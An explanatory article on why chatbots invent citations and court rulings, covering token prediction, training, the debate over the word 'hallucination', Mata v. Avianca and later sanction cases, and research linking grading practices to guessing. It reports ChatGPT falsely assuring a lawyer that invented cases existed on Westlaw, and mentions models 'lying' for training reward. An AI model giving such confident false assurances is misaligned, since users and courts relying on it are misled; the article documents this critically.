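# Why chatbots invent citations and legal cases

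## How a chatbot produces an answer, and what "hallucination" means

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022; Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude work on the same principles. People use chatbots to explain, translate and draft, and also to find sources, such as an article for an essay or a ruling for a legal brief. Some of the references chatbots give are real, but others name books, articles or court cases that do not exist, complete with author, date and page number. Researchers and journalists call these inventions "hallucinations". Chatbots produce them by the same procedure as correct answers.

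### One token at a time

These chatbots run on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Before the model processes a question, software splits the text into small units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. A full reference to a journal article is about 30 words long, which takes 40 tokens or more.

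The model takes the tokens so far, meaning the user's question plus any of the answer already written, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the step with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". "Right" is a likely next word, but so are "around" and "back". The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, explain that the program can choose at random among the most probable tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, which gives the text some of the variety of human writing. This is why the same question can get a different answer the second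 time. Newer "reasoning" models generate hidden text before the visible answer, also token by token.

Suppose a student asks for an article on homework and sleep in teenagers. The probabilities in the table below are made up, and each row combines what would really be several tokens.

| Piece of the reference | What the program picks | Probability | Other likely candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Carter, J. | 12% | Miller, Chen, Johnson |
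| Year | 2014 | 15% | 2012, 2016, 2017 |
| Title | "Homework load and sleep duration in adolescents" | 5% | many similar wordings |
| Journal | *Journal of Adolescent Health* | 35% | *Sleep Medicine* |
| Volume and pages | 54, 318–325 | 2% | hundreds of other numbers |

The article in this example does not exist, but every part of the reference is plausible. Carter is a common surname, the title echoes the student's words, the journal is real and publishes on such subjects, and eight pages is a normal length. The parts also fit together, because the model computes every probability from the text already on the page.

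Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 0.0000063, or one chance in 160,000. The program could have produced a very large number of other references for the same student, nearly all just as neat and nearly all non-existent. No step in the calculation checks the finished reference against a library catalogue.

The same procedure can produce a perfect reference. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 *Nature* paper on the structure of DNA appears in so many textbooks and bibliographies that the chatbot is close to certain to produce each piece of its reference correctly after the one before it. If each of five pieces had a 98 per cent probability of being correct, the whole reference would be correct about nine times in ten. A reader cannot tell from their form alone which of the two finished references is correct.

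### Where the probabilities come from

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly predicts the next word. Its early predictions are largely random. After each round, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the large set of numbers that make up the model, so that the actual next word becomes a little more probable. Over millions of sentences, the predictions improve, and the model picks up grammar, style and a great deal of factual material. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking which statements are true. The research paper behind it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), proves that pretraining would lead to some errors even if every sentence in the text were correct.

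Pretraining produces a "base model", which continues a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a usable one. According to OpenAI, people, including academics and other experts, give feedback on the model's responses, and developers use that feedback in reinforcement learning, which makes well-rated kinds of response more probable. At this stage, developers aim to make the chatbot follow instructions, avoid harmful content and get its facts right. They can also make "I don't know" a likely response to questions the model cannot answer.

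Neither stage stores a library of documents in the model. OpenAI calls its models "learning machines, not databases", and a finished model has no access to the text used to train it. The company acknowledges that models do occasionally repeat widely quoted passages. A sentence that occurs thousands of times in the training text can make each successive word so probable that the model reproduces the whole sentence, but an article mentioned only once or twice may have little effect on the model. When a chatbot without a search engine supplies a reference, it therefore composes the reference as it does any other sentence. Many chatbots can now fetch documents from the web and pass them to the model before it answers. This method, called retrieval, makes invention less frequent but does not eliminate it.

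The common explanation that chatbots invent answers because they "always have to answer" is only partly right. The probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to 100 per cent, so the program can always pick one. But the tokens it picks can form the reply "I don't know", which researchers call abstaining. A model that abstained on every question would never state a falsehood, as Kalai and colleagues observe, but it would be of little use.

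How often a model abstains depends on its training. OpenAI tested two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to give a specific answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the older o4-mini. Both models write token by token, so writing that way does not force a model to guess.

### What counts as a hallucination

Most researchers now use "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. Garbled spelling and nonsense don't count because they aren't plausible. A short story that the user asked for doesn't count either, nor does a guess clearly labeled as one, because neither is presented as fact.

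Researchers have often defined hallucination, in an older sense of the word, as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). This definition suits programs that summarise or translate, because their output can be compared with a source document, but it suits open questions less well. Many writers therefore distinguish "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict what the user supplied, from "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training text or the outside world. An invented court case offered in reply to a general question about the law is extrinsic.

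Several other faults produce false statements too, and it helps to keep them apart, because they have different causes.

To lie is to say something you believe is false in order to mislead. The J. Carter reference was not a lie in this sense, since the program did not have the correct reference available and then substitute a false one. Farquhar and colleagues treat cases where a model "lies" (their quotation marks) in pursuit of a reward during training as a separate mechanism.

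In a reasoning slip, the chatbot has the information it needs but makes an error in working out the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials, and two other chatbots gave answers that included six and seven. Kalai and colleagues class this as an intrinsic hallucination, while Farquhar and colleagues prefer to exclude reasoning failures from the category. The narrower usage is more helpful for citations, because working more carefully can correct a letter count but can't supply an article's page numbers when that information is missing.

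A chatbot can also repeat a popular misconception that appears often enough in its training text. Asking the same question several times can help distinguish this kind of mistake from an arbitrary error, because a learned misconception tends to come back the same each time. When Farquhar and colleagues repeatedly asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the correct variant and sometimes a wrong one, which marks the error as arbitrary.

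A student can test a reference by asking for it in several fresh conversations. If the title or the year keeps changing, the reference is probably invented. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that it is real. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that methods which look for inconsistency cannot detect a model that is consistently wrong. Once somebody publishes an invented reference, it may also enter the training text of a later model, which then repeats it consistently.

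### Three faults in a citation

A citation implies that a work exists, that any quoted words appear in it, and that it supports the sentence citing it. A chatbot can get any of these wrong.

A citation is fabricated if no work matches its full description. Fabricated citations often contain real parts, so they can pass a quick check. In February 2023, Hussam Alkaissi and Samy McFarlane reported in the medical journal *Cureus* that they had asked ChatGPT for references to support a biological text it had written. It supplied five, each with an identification number from PubMed, the main database of medical research. None of the titles existed, and the numbers belonged to unrelated papers. A reader who checked only that each number led to a paper would have been reassured.

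The second fault is a false quotation from a real source. For example, a chatbot might attribute the sentence "Every additional hour of homework costs an adolescent twenty minutes of rest" to a real article on homework and sleep. The article may reach a similar conclusion, but it doesn't contain that sentence. A reader would have to search the full text to discover this, because a catalogue would only confirm that the article exists.

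Misrepresentation is harder to catch. The article exists and any quotation from it is accurate, but it doesn't support the claim. An article cited for a link between homework and sleep may have found one only among sixteen-year-olds, found none, or reported someone else's view in order to reject it. In law, the equivalent is a brief that cites a real ruling for a point the court never decided. Only someone who reads the relevant pages will notice. People misrepresent sources too, so this is weak evidence that a chatbot was involved, much weaker than a fabricated citation.

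### The argument over the word

Computer scientists used the term "hallucination" well before chatbots. From around 2000, researchers in computer vision, the branch of computing that deals with images, used "face hallucination" for the useful technique of adding detail to a blurred photograph of a face. Farquhar and colleagues trace the term to the idea of filling in details without grounds for them, whether as a deliberate technique or as a fault. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) also places the term's origin in work on images. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy wrote that a small language model had "hallucinated" a web address, which was in effect an invented citation. Newspapers began using the word after the release of ChatGPT.

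The term "hallucination" has never had a settled meaning. Müller and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. Another study they cite found a gap between how researchers define the term and how the people affected experience what it describes.

People understand the word "hallucination" at once, and it conveys that the model has created something, where "error" might suggest a misprint. But a person who hallucinates sees or hears something that is not there, and there is no evidence that a chatbot sees or hears anything. Pantsar and Fabry add that hallucination is a matter of perception, while a chatbot's mistakes occur in the production of language. The word also hints at a temporary disorder in a system that normally perceives the world correctly, but in the J. Carter example every step ran as designed.

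Several medical writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". In psychiatry, a patient, often one with dementia or a brain injury, confabulates by unknowingly filling a gap in memory with made-up details. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that the term fits because a language model builds its answers from learned patterns and context, without sensory experience or intent to deceive. Vannacci (2026) also favours the term in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to *NEJM AI*.

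"Confabulation" describes what a reader sees better than "hallucination" does, because the chatbot fills a gap with fluent text. As an explanation, though, the word has its own problems. Smith and colleagues see it as an advantage that the word doesn't imply consciousness, yet they define it as producing a false memory, and a memory in the ordinary sense requires someone who has experienced something. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* limits the similarity to observable behaviour and finds the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different.

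Researchers also use "confabulation" in nearly opposite senses. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies it to wrong answers that persist whatever the settings. Anyone reading a research paper that uses the word has to check which sense the writers intend.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow argued in 2024 that the right word is "bullshit" rather than "hallucination", using the term as the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it in a 1986 essay. In Frankfurt's account, a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter speaks with "indifference to how things really are", like a student who talks at length in a seminar without having done the reading.

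Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit, which Pantsar and Fabry set out in their reply. "Hard" bullshit requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, while "soft" bullshit requires only indifference to the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a language model exists to produce text that looks like human writing. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey the truth, so its output is at least soft bullshit. They think one could also argue that it is hard bullshit, but concede that this argument rests on more disputable ideas about what an intention is.

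Much of this is persuasive. It treats correct answers and inventions as products of the same process, which implies that a confident tone is no evidence of accuracy. But Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter always has some ulterior motive. Without one, he argues, the charge fails, because an actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to its truth. He also argues that a device can track the truth indirectly. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, but it still helps a walker find north. Likewise, the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the true one.

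The compass comparison holds for *Romeo and Juliet*, and for Watson and Crick, because a great many texts agree about them. It is much weaker for the page numbers of an obscure article, where the training text may give almost no direction. Invented citations mostly involve details like these, and for them the Glasgow philosophers' description is hard to fault.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater also make the stronger claim that everything a chatbot writes is bullshit because of how the system works, but indifference to truth seems to be a matter of degree. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a numerical index of this indifference and reports that training on human feedback is associated with more of it. The gap between 52 per cent and 1 per cent in OpenAI's abstention figures suggests that training can also reduce it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that "I don't know" is just one more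 convincing sentence. But for a student deciding whether to trust a reference, a model that produces that sentence at the right moments is much more useful than one that doesn't.

Pantsar and Fabry reject all three words and ask what we would lose if we stopped comparing chatbots to human minds altogether. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern that such words encourage people to credit a program with perception or belief. "Mistake" avoids that danger, but it also covers miscounting letters and repeating myths, so it doesn't distinguish those errors from inventing a court case. "Hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but it has a usable definition and is still the word most researchers, journalists and judges use.

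## Mata v. Avianca: a lawsuit argued with invented cases, and the court decisions since

In February 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador in August 2019. His lawyers defended the claim with rulings that ChatGPT had invented, and in June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, made them pay a $5,000 penalty. Judges still quote *Mata v. Avianca* when a lawyer files fabricated citations. The case is also unusually well documented, because Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) draws on the lawyers' sworn statements, their testimony and a record of what one of them had typed into ChatGPT.

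### A claim that was out of time

The Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability for international flights, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata first sued in 2020, while Avianca was in bankruptcy, and American law automatically halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company. He filed again about two and a half years after the flight. Avianca moved the case from a state court to a federal one and in January 2023 asked the judge to dismiss it as filed too late. Mata's lawyers needed rulings to show that the bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled," the time limit.

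Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had about thirty years' experience, all of it in state courts. He was not admitted to practise in this federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the papers Schwartz wrote. Their firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the big commercial databases, and its subscription to another research service, Fastcase, gave it only limited access to federal rulings. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from his family and the press and assumed it was "a super search engine".

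Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. ChatGPT described the treaty and the bankruptcy rules in general terms, suggested that the answer depended on the country, and then asserted that bankruptcy does pause the limit, without citing any case law. Schwartz next asked for case law in support, then for "specific holdings in federal cases", then for more cases. Nearly every request included the conclusion he wanted. ChatGPT picks likely next words, and a likely continuation of such a request is a ruling that reaches that conclusion. Castel wrote that when Schwartz asked for cases, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

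On 1 March 2023 LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury and filed it. He had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases. Schwartz had seen only the summaries and excerpts that ChatGPT gave him.

### The ruling in "Varghese"

One of the invented rulings was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with the correctly formatted reference 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). An American lawyer would read this as a 2019 decision of the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, one of the courts just below the Supreme Court, printed at page 1339 in volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series.

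Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the ruling. On 15 March they told the court that they could not locate most of the cases in the brief, and that the few they had located did not support Mata's argument. Castel's own search also failed, and in April he ordered LoDuca to hand in copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time in a letter that said he was on vacation. Schwartz was the one who was away, and LoDuca later admitted that he had known what the letter said when he signed it.

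On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit, a sworn written statement, that Schwartz had prepared for him. He attached the supposed text of eight of the nine decisions, some only as excerpts. "Varghese" looked real because it named three real appeals judges, had a docket number (the court's file number) and discussed the exact point in dispute, how a bankruptcy affects the Montreal Convention's time limit. When the details were checked, they turned out to be wrong.

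| Detail in "Varghese" | What Castel found |
|---|---|
| Reference: 925 F.3d 1339 | The reference leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a 2019 ruling by a different appeals court |
| Docket number: 18-13694 | The number belongs to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Judges: Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | All three exist, but Higginbotham belongs to the Fifth Circuit |
| Plaintiff | First Susan Varghese, suing over a death; then Anish Varghese, who lost his seat on an overbooked flight |
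| Plaintiff's bankruptcy | First under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy law, later under Chapter 13, with no explanation |
| Ending | The text breaks off without a conclusion |

The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the ruling was not authentic. No one named Varghese had been a party to a case there since the court's electronic filing system began in 2010.

Castel found three kinds of faulty citation in "Varghese." Six of the cases did not exist as cited. A Supreme Court ruling involving the airline El Al was real but did not contain the quoted words. Other cases were real but irrelevant to the point they were cited for. One of these, *In re Rimstat*, is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct under the same rule that Castel later applied to Schwartz and LoDuca.

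Some of the flaws were visible without a legal database. Another invented ruling, "Petersen v. Iran Air", confused the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cited itself as precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in "Varghese" "gibberish" and thought reading even its opening passages would have alerted LoDuca.

### Asking ChatGPT whether the case was real

Schwartz had tried to look up "Varghese" and failed. He testified that he assumed the ruling was unpublished or otherwise hard to access, and said, "I just never thought it could be made up." He also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was a real case. It answered that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, and it gave a similar assurance about the other cases. ChatGPT had not searched either database. It had generated the assurance the same way it generated the citation. Researchers have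 since tested how well chatbots check their own answers.

Schwartz gave two accounts of this exchange. In an affidavit of 25 May, the first document in which either lawyer admitted that the cases were bogus, he attached screenshots and wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content". That suggested he had asked before filing and been misled. In a second statement, on 6 June, he said he had asked after 4 May, when Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned. By then, he wrote, he strongly suspected that the case was fake, and the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted the change of story against him.

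### Why the judge punished what came next

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs, files or later relies on a document in a federal lawsuit vouches, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel wrote that a fake opinion is not "existing law".

Carelessness alone, however, was not enough for a penalty, because Castel had raised the matter himself, without a request from Avianca. In that situation, the appeals court above him requires "subjective bad faith", which includes deliberately avoiding a fact that one strongly suspects. When the opposing side asks for sanctions, a court may punish conduct that was merely unreasonable, but the lawyer first has 21 days to withdraw the document.

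Schwartz's violation therefore lay in the April affidavit. By the time he prepared it, he had read Avianca's objections, understood that the judge could not find the cases either, and failed to produce one of them, "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines". He still did not tell the court that he had been unable to find "Varghese". Castel wrote that poor research "would merely have been objectively unreasonable". LoDuca's bad faith began earlier, with a brief he signed without any inquiry, and continued with his false claim about a vacation and an affidavit he had no basis to swear to.

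Schwartz had also claimed that he used ChatGPT only to "supplement" his research. At the hearing on 8 June he conceded that he had done no other research, apart from a failed attempt on Fastcase. In a footnote to this exchange, Castel quotes the tea party in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where Alice objects that she can't take more tea because she has had none.

Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had owned up soon after Avianca's objections or the April orders. Their silence wasted other people's time and money. He also worried that a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity.

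Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm shared the $5,000 penalty. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented ruling. Castel aimed for the smallest sum that would deter others, and he considered the lawyers' remorse, their clean records and the publicity they had already received. He did not order them to apologise, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". On the same day he dismissed Mata's lawsuit, holding that bankruptcy cannot pause the Convention's two-year time limit. A search of a proper database would probably have turned up little to help Mata.

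### What Charlotin's database covers

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had naively expected the publicity around the case to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In May 2025, a new database listed 116 decisions from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, had started the database a month earlier. He told Amanda Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, that he had found little data on the problem and wanted to know whether it was serious.

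Charlotin includes a decision if the court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on content invented by AI. An accusation from the other side is not enough, although he does include some decisions in which the use of AI was not confirmed. The person at fault is usually a lawyer or a party to the case, but in November 2025 Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order because of a judge's false quotations, and a German court cut an expert's fee to zero.

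Fabricated citations are the most common fault, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), but other entries involve false quotations or real rulings that do not support the argument. Most of the decisions do not name the AI program, and in many the judge inferred from the errors that one had been used.

The database leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. Detection often depends on the opposing lawyer, and sometimes there isn't one. The database also leaves out fake citations with no connection to AI. Its coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to obtain.

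The total has still grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, roughly 90 per cent of them from that year. A copy of the database from April 2026 has 1,352. Robert reports that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

Charlotin doesn't consider this a large number, "all things considered". *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, compares the count with the total number of cases. When the database had about 955 American entries, that came to one for every 41,000 or so cases filed in the United States since the start of 2023. But the 955 are only the filings that someone caught and a judge wrote about, while the 40 million cases include many in which nobody used AI or filed a legal brief. The true rate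 among briefs written with a chatbot must be much higher, but nobody can calculate it from these figures.

Most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves. Nadia Hicks of the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes American court records, reported in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (November 2026) that more than 800 of the more than 2,000 decisions involved licensed lawyers. She notes that people often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. They may also not know how to check what it gives them. One plaintiff in Indiana, whose filing contained an invented case, got the court's permission to submit a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more inventions.

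### Payne v. State: from the prosecutor's brief to the judge's order

In *Mata* the judge discovered the invented rulings before he decided anything. In Georgia they ended up in a judge's own decision.

Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI software to draft a brief opposing Hannah Payne's request for a new trial and did not verify the citations. Payne is serving life in prison plus 13 years for the murder of Kenneth Herring, whom she shot in 2019 during a traffic dispute. Leslie used the software again for a proposed order, a draft ruling that a lawyer writes for the judge to adopt or amend.

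Law & Crime reports that Leslie's draft was 37 pages long and that the final order, which the trial judge issued on 12 September 2025, was 33. Someone had evidently edited the draft, but the order, which denied Payne a new trial, still contained at least nine citations to cases that either did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for.

Payne appealed to the Georgia Supreme Court, where Leslie filed another brief with faulty citations. Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases* (2026) describes a March 2026 hearing at which the justices confronted her. Leslie replied that the order had been revised after she prepared it. One justice pointed out that her own earlier brief cited the same nonexistent cases.

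Nine days later she admitted in an affidavit that she had used AI. She identified 12 faulty citations beyond the nine the court had listed, and withdrew nine more from her appeal brief.

On 5 May 2026, in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, the Georgia Supreme Court barred Leslie from practising before it for six months and required her to complete 12 extra hours of legal training before applying to return. The court also admonished her and the district attorney's office. Two justices dissented from admonishing the office, because the district attorney had already apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. The majority replied that it was admonishing the office, on whose behalf Leslie had filed the briefs, and not the district attorney personally.

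The court also cancelled the trial judge's order and sent the case back for a new one, which neither side's lawyers may draft. It spent its time on the citations instead of deciding whether Payne deserves a new trial, so she has to wait for an answer.

When a brief cites an invented case, the opposing side has a strong reason to challenge it. But once a judge has signed an order containing the citation, another lawyer might repeat it in good faith. The Georgia Supreme Court therefore urged trial judges to read proposed orders carefully, keeping in mind that AI may have written them.

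### The suspension in Ohio

On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer, Arleesha Wilson. The part of the disciplinary case involving AI arose from a lawsuit in which she represented a security company against the city of Cleveland, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). In 2025 the city told the federal court that four of the cases in her brief did not exist, and that some of her quotations did not appear in the opinions she had cited.

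The court ordered her to produce the four cases or explain why she couldn't. She sent in 1,395 pages of rulings, which she described as copies of everything she had cited, but the four cases were not among them. At a hearing she offered three other cases, with different years, different courts or slightly different names. She confirmed that she had used AI only when the judge asked, and then acknowledged that she could not find the four cases. The judge also found that she had misrepresented seven real cases, and imposed a $7,500 penalty in October 2025.

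Wilson's case closely resembles *Mata*. In both, lawyers were ordered to produce the rulings and tried to satisfy the order with something else. But her suspension does not show how Ohio punishes lawyers for invented cases alone, because the disciplinary complaint covered five client matters. In one, a dispute over a commercial roof, her former clients won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, which is nearly all of the more than $647,000 she owes. She had also agreed to pay off the $7,500 at $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. Court News Ohio lists dishonesty about the four cases as one ground for the suspension, alongside neglect of clients, incompetent work and false statements to courts.

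### What courts require of a filing

None of these courts objected to AI itself. Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, and the Georgia Supreme Court noted that it has no rule against responsible use. Both relied on older duties. Rule 11 binds lawyers and people who represent themselves, and Georgia's Rule 7 requires everyone who files a document to check it carefully "for truthfulness and accuracy". In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the main national body for lawyers, issued its first formal ethics opinion on generative AI, which also applies existing duties of competence and honesty and creates no new ones.

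Some courts have gone further. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule requiring filings to include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Clio expects that such rules "will probably not age well", since lawyers have always had to supervise work done in their name. For someone without legal training, though, an explicit instruction to check that each case exists may be more useful than a general duty of reasonable inquiry.

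According to an *ABA Journal* report reposted by Currier (2026), courts had also admonished lawyers over the past year for failing to spot and report fake citations in their opponents' filings.

The consequences vary widely. Many of the decisions that Charlotin lists for November 2025 brought only a warning or no penalty. A court in Washington state fined a man representing himself $100, and a court in Colorado made a lawyer pay $28,000, most of it in costs. A court in Vermont required a lawyer to file its order in all of the lawyer's pending cases in the state's superior court.

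### Whether penalties have slowed the growth

The number of court cases involving invented citations was still climbing steeply at the end of 2025, although lawyers had been reading about *Mata* for two and a half years. In an analysis for Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford University that studies internet law, Riana Pfefferkorn examined the American cases involving lawyers. She found new ones appearing so often that "the data became outdated almost immediately".

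The number of cases began to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

A delay in recording may explain part of the fall. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. Yet the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 of the older decisions later. He will probably find more from the recent quarters too.

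A smaller count, limited to British cases, shows no decline. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks confirmed and suspected cases in the United Kingdom, had counted 76 by 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*). Eight weeks later he published *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

Charlotin attributes the apparent American decline largely to better AI tools. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96 per cent of law students in summer jobs at firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. If more people are using AI and fewer are caught citing invented cases, each use has probably become safer, which fits his explanation. But Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that newer models were not always better. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 per cent of its legal citations,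 significantly more than early versions of the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, though, and its successors may do better.

Penalties may have contributed, since they grew heavier over the same period. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) described courts toughening their response in June. But the most serious penalties threaten a lawyer's licence, and most people in the database don't have one. If penalties were the main cause, the number of lawyers caught should have fallen much faster than the number of people representing themselves. The quarterly totals don't separate the two groups, so for now Charlotin's explanation is more plausible.

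A fall in fabricated citations could also hide a rise in misrepresented ones, which are harder to detect. Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained of invented quotations in the other side's brief. The lawyer responsible admitted the next day to revising the brief with AI, and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

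## A birthday and a thesis title: why training leads to invented facts

Steven Schwartz's leading requests practically invited ChatGPT to make up rulings, but chatbots also invent facts in answer to neutral questions, even when they are allowed not to answer. In May 2025 Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and three colleagues asked the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

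Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. None of them searched the web.

| Source | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout, from Meta | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT, 2007 |
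| The real dissertation | "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |

All three invented titles would suit a machine learning researcher, and ChatGPT gave the right university. In OpenAI's article about the research, Kalai and colleagues describe a single widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong titles.

They published their explanation in September 2025, and *Nature* has since published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Part of the explanation is that developers grade their models in a way that rewards guessing. The rest is about why pretraining would lead a model to state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true.

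### Rules and arbitrary facts

Spelling follows rules, so a model that has processed enough English can distinguish "Greetings" from the misspelling "Greatings", even in a sentence it has never encountered. But a million other people's birthdays wouldn't help it work out Kalai's, because birthdays follow no rule. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. If one is missing from the training text, even a better model can't infer it from the rest.

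A model that only repeated error-free training text word for word, or replied "I don't know" to everything, could still avoid falsehoods, but it would be very poor at predicting new text, which is what pretraining adjusts a model to do. A good predictor has to give some probability to sentences it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that offers "sandwich" after "tuna" makes a reasonable suggestion, but a program that composes whole sentences of this kind by itself, with a name, a place and a day, will mostly describe things that never happened.

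The falsehoods come from fitting a model to the patterns of a large body of text, so a program that produced whole paragraphs at once would have the same problem. The argument doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time.

### Writing a true statement and judging one

Reliably writing true statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true, because the writer must in effect reject all the false statements that would fit just as well.

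To put a number on this, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the statements in the test are true and come from the same kind of text as the training data. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it gives every possible statement a probability. If the probability is above a cut-off, the verdict is "true", and otherwise it is "false". The cut-off is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. They then prove that, for any model after pretraining,

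error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The sign ≥ means "is at least", so the formula gives a minimum. The last column of the table applies the formula to a woman whose birthday the training text never mentions. The model has no information about the date, so it gives all 365 dates the same probability.

| Term | Meaning | Value for the unknown birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Share of the statements the model writes that are false | 364/365 |
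| Misclassification rate | Share of wrong verdicts in the Is-It-Valid test | 1/2 |
| V | The plausible statements that are true; the bars around V mean "the number of" | 1 |
| E | The plausible statements that are false; the bars mean the same | 364 |
| δ (delta) | How badly calibrated the model is | 0 |

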